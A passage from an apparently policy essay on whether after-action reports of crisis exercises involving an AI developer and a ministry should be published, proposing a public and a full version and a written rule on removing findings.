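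There are also serious arguments for secrecy. A report that explains how a developer missed a break-in is useful to the next attacker and could become evidence in a lawsuit like California's. Evaluators may also describe a minister's misunderstanding more gently if they know it will be in the newspapers. After-action reports on nuclear exercises are somewhat reassuring, because they are generally public and evaluators still record weaknesses in them. But given the wide differences between FEMA's regions, it is unclear how many weaknesses evaluators leave out.

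The organisers can resolve most of the conflict by writing two versions. The public one, due within Hallett's three months, can give the objectives, the result for each of the five steps, what the planners supplied in advance, and every correction, with its deadline and the post of the person responsible. The full version, for the institute and a parliamentary committee, also includes the logs, the staff names and any flaw that attackers could still use. Once a company has fixed a flaw, the organisers can publish the details.

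Neither the developer nor the ministry should decide alone what to remove from the findings. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps weaken its conclusions. In an exercise, the same rule should bind the minister's office, whose mistakes are usually the most embarrassing and often the most useful to know about. The organisers should have the developer and the ministry agree to this rule in writing before the exercise starts, when neither knows which of them will want deletions.
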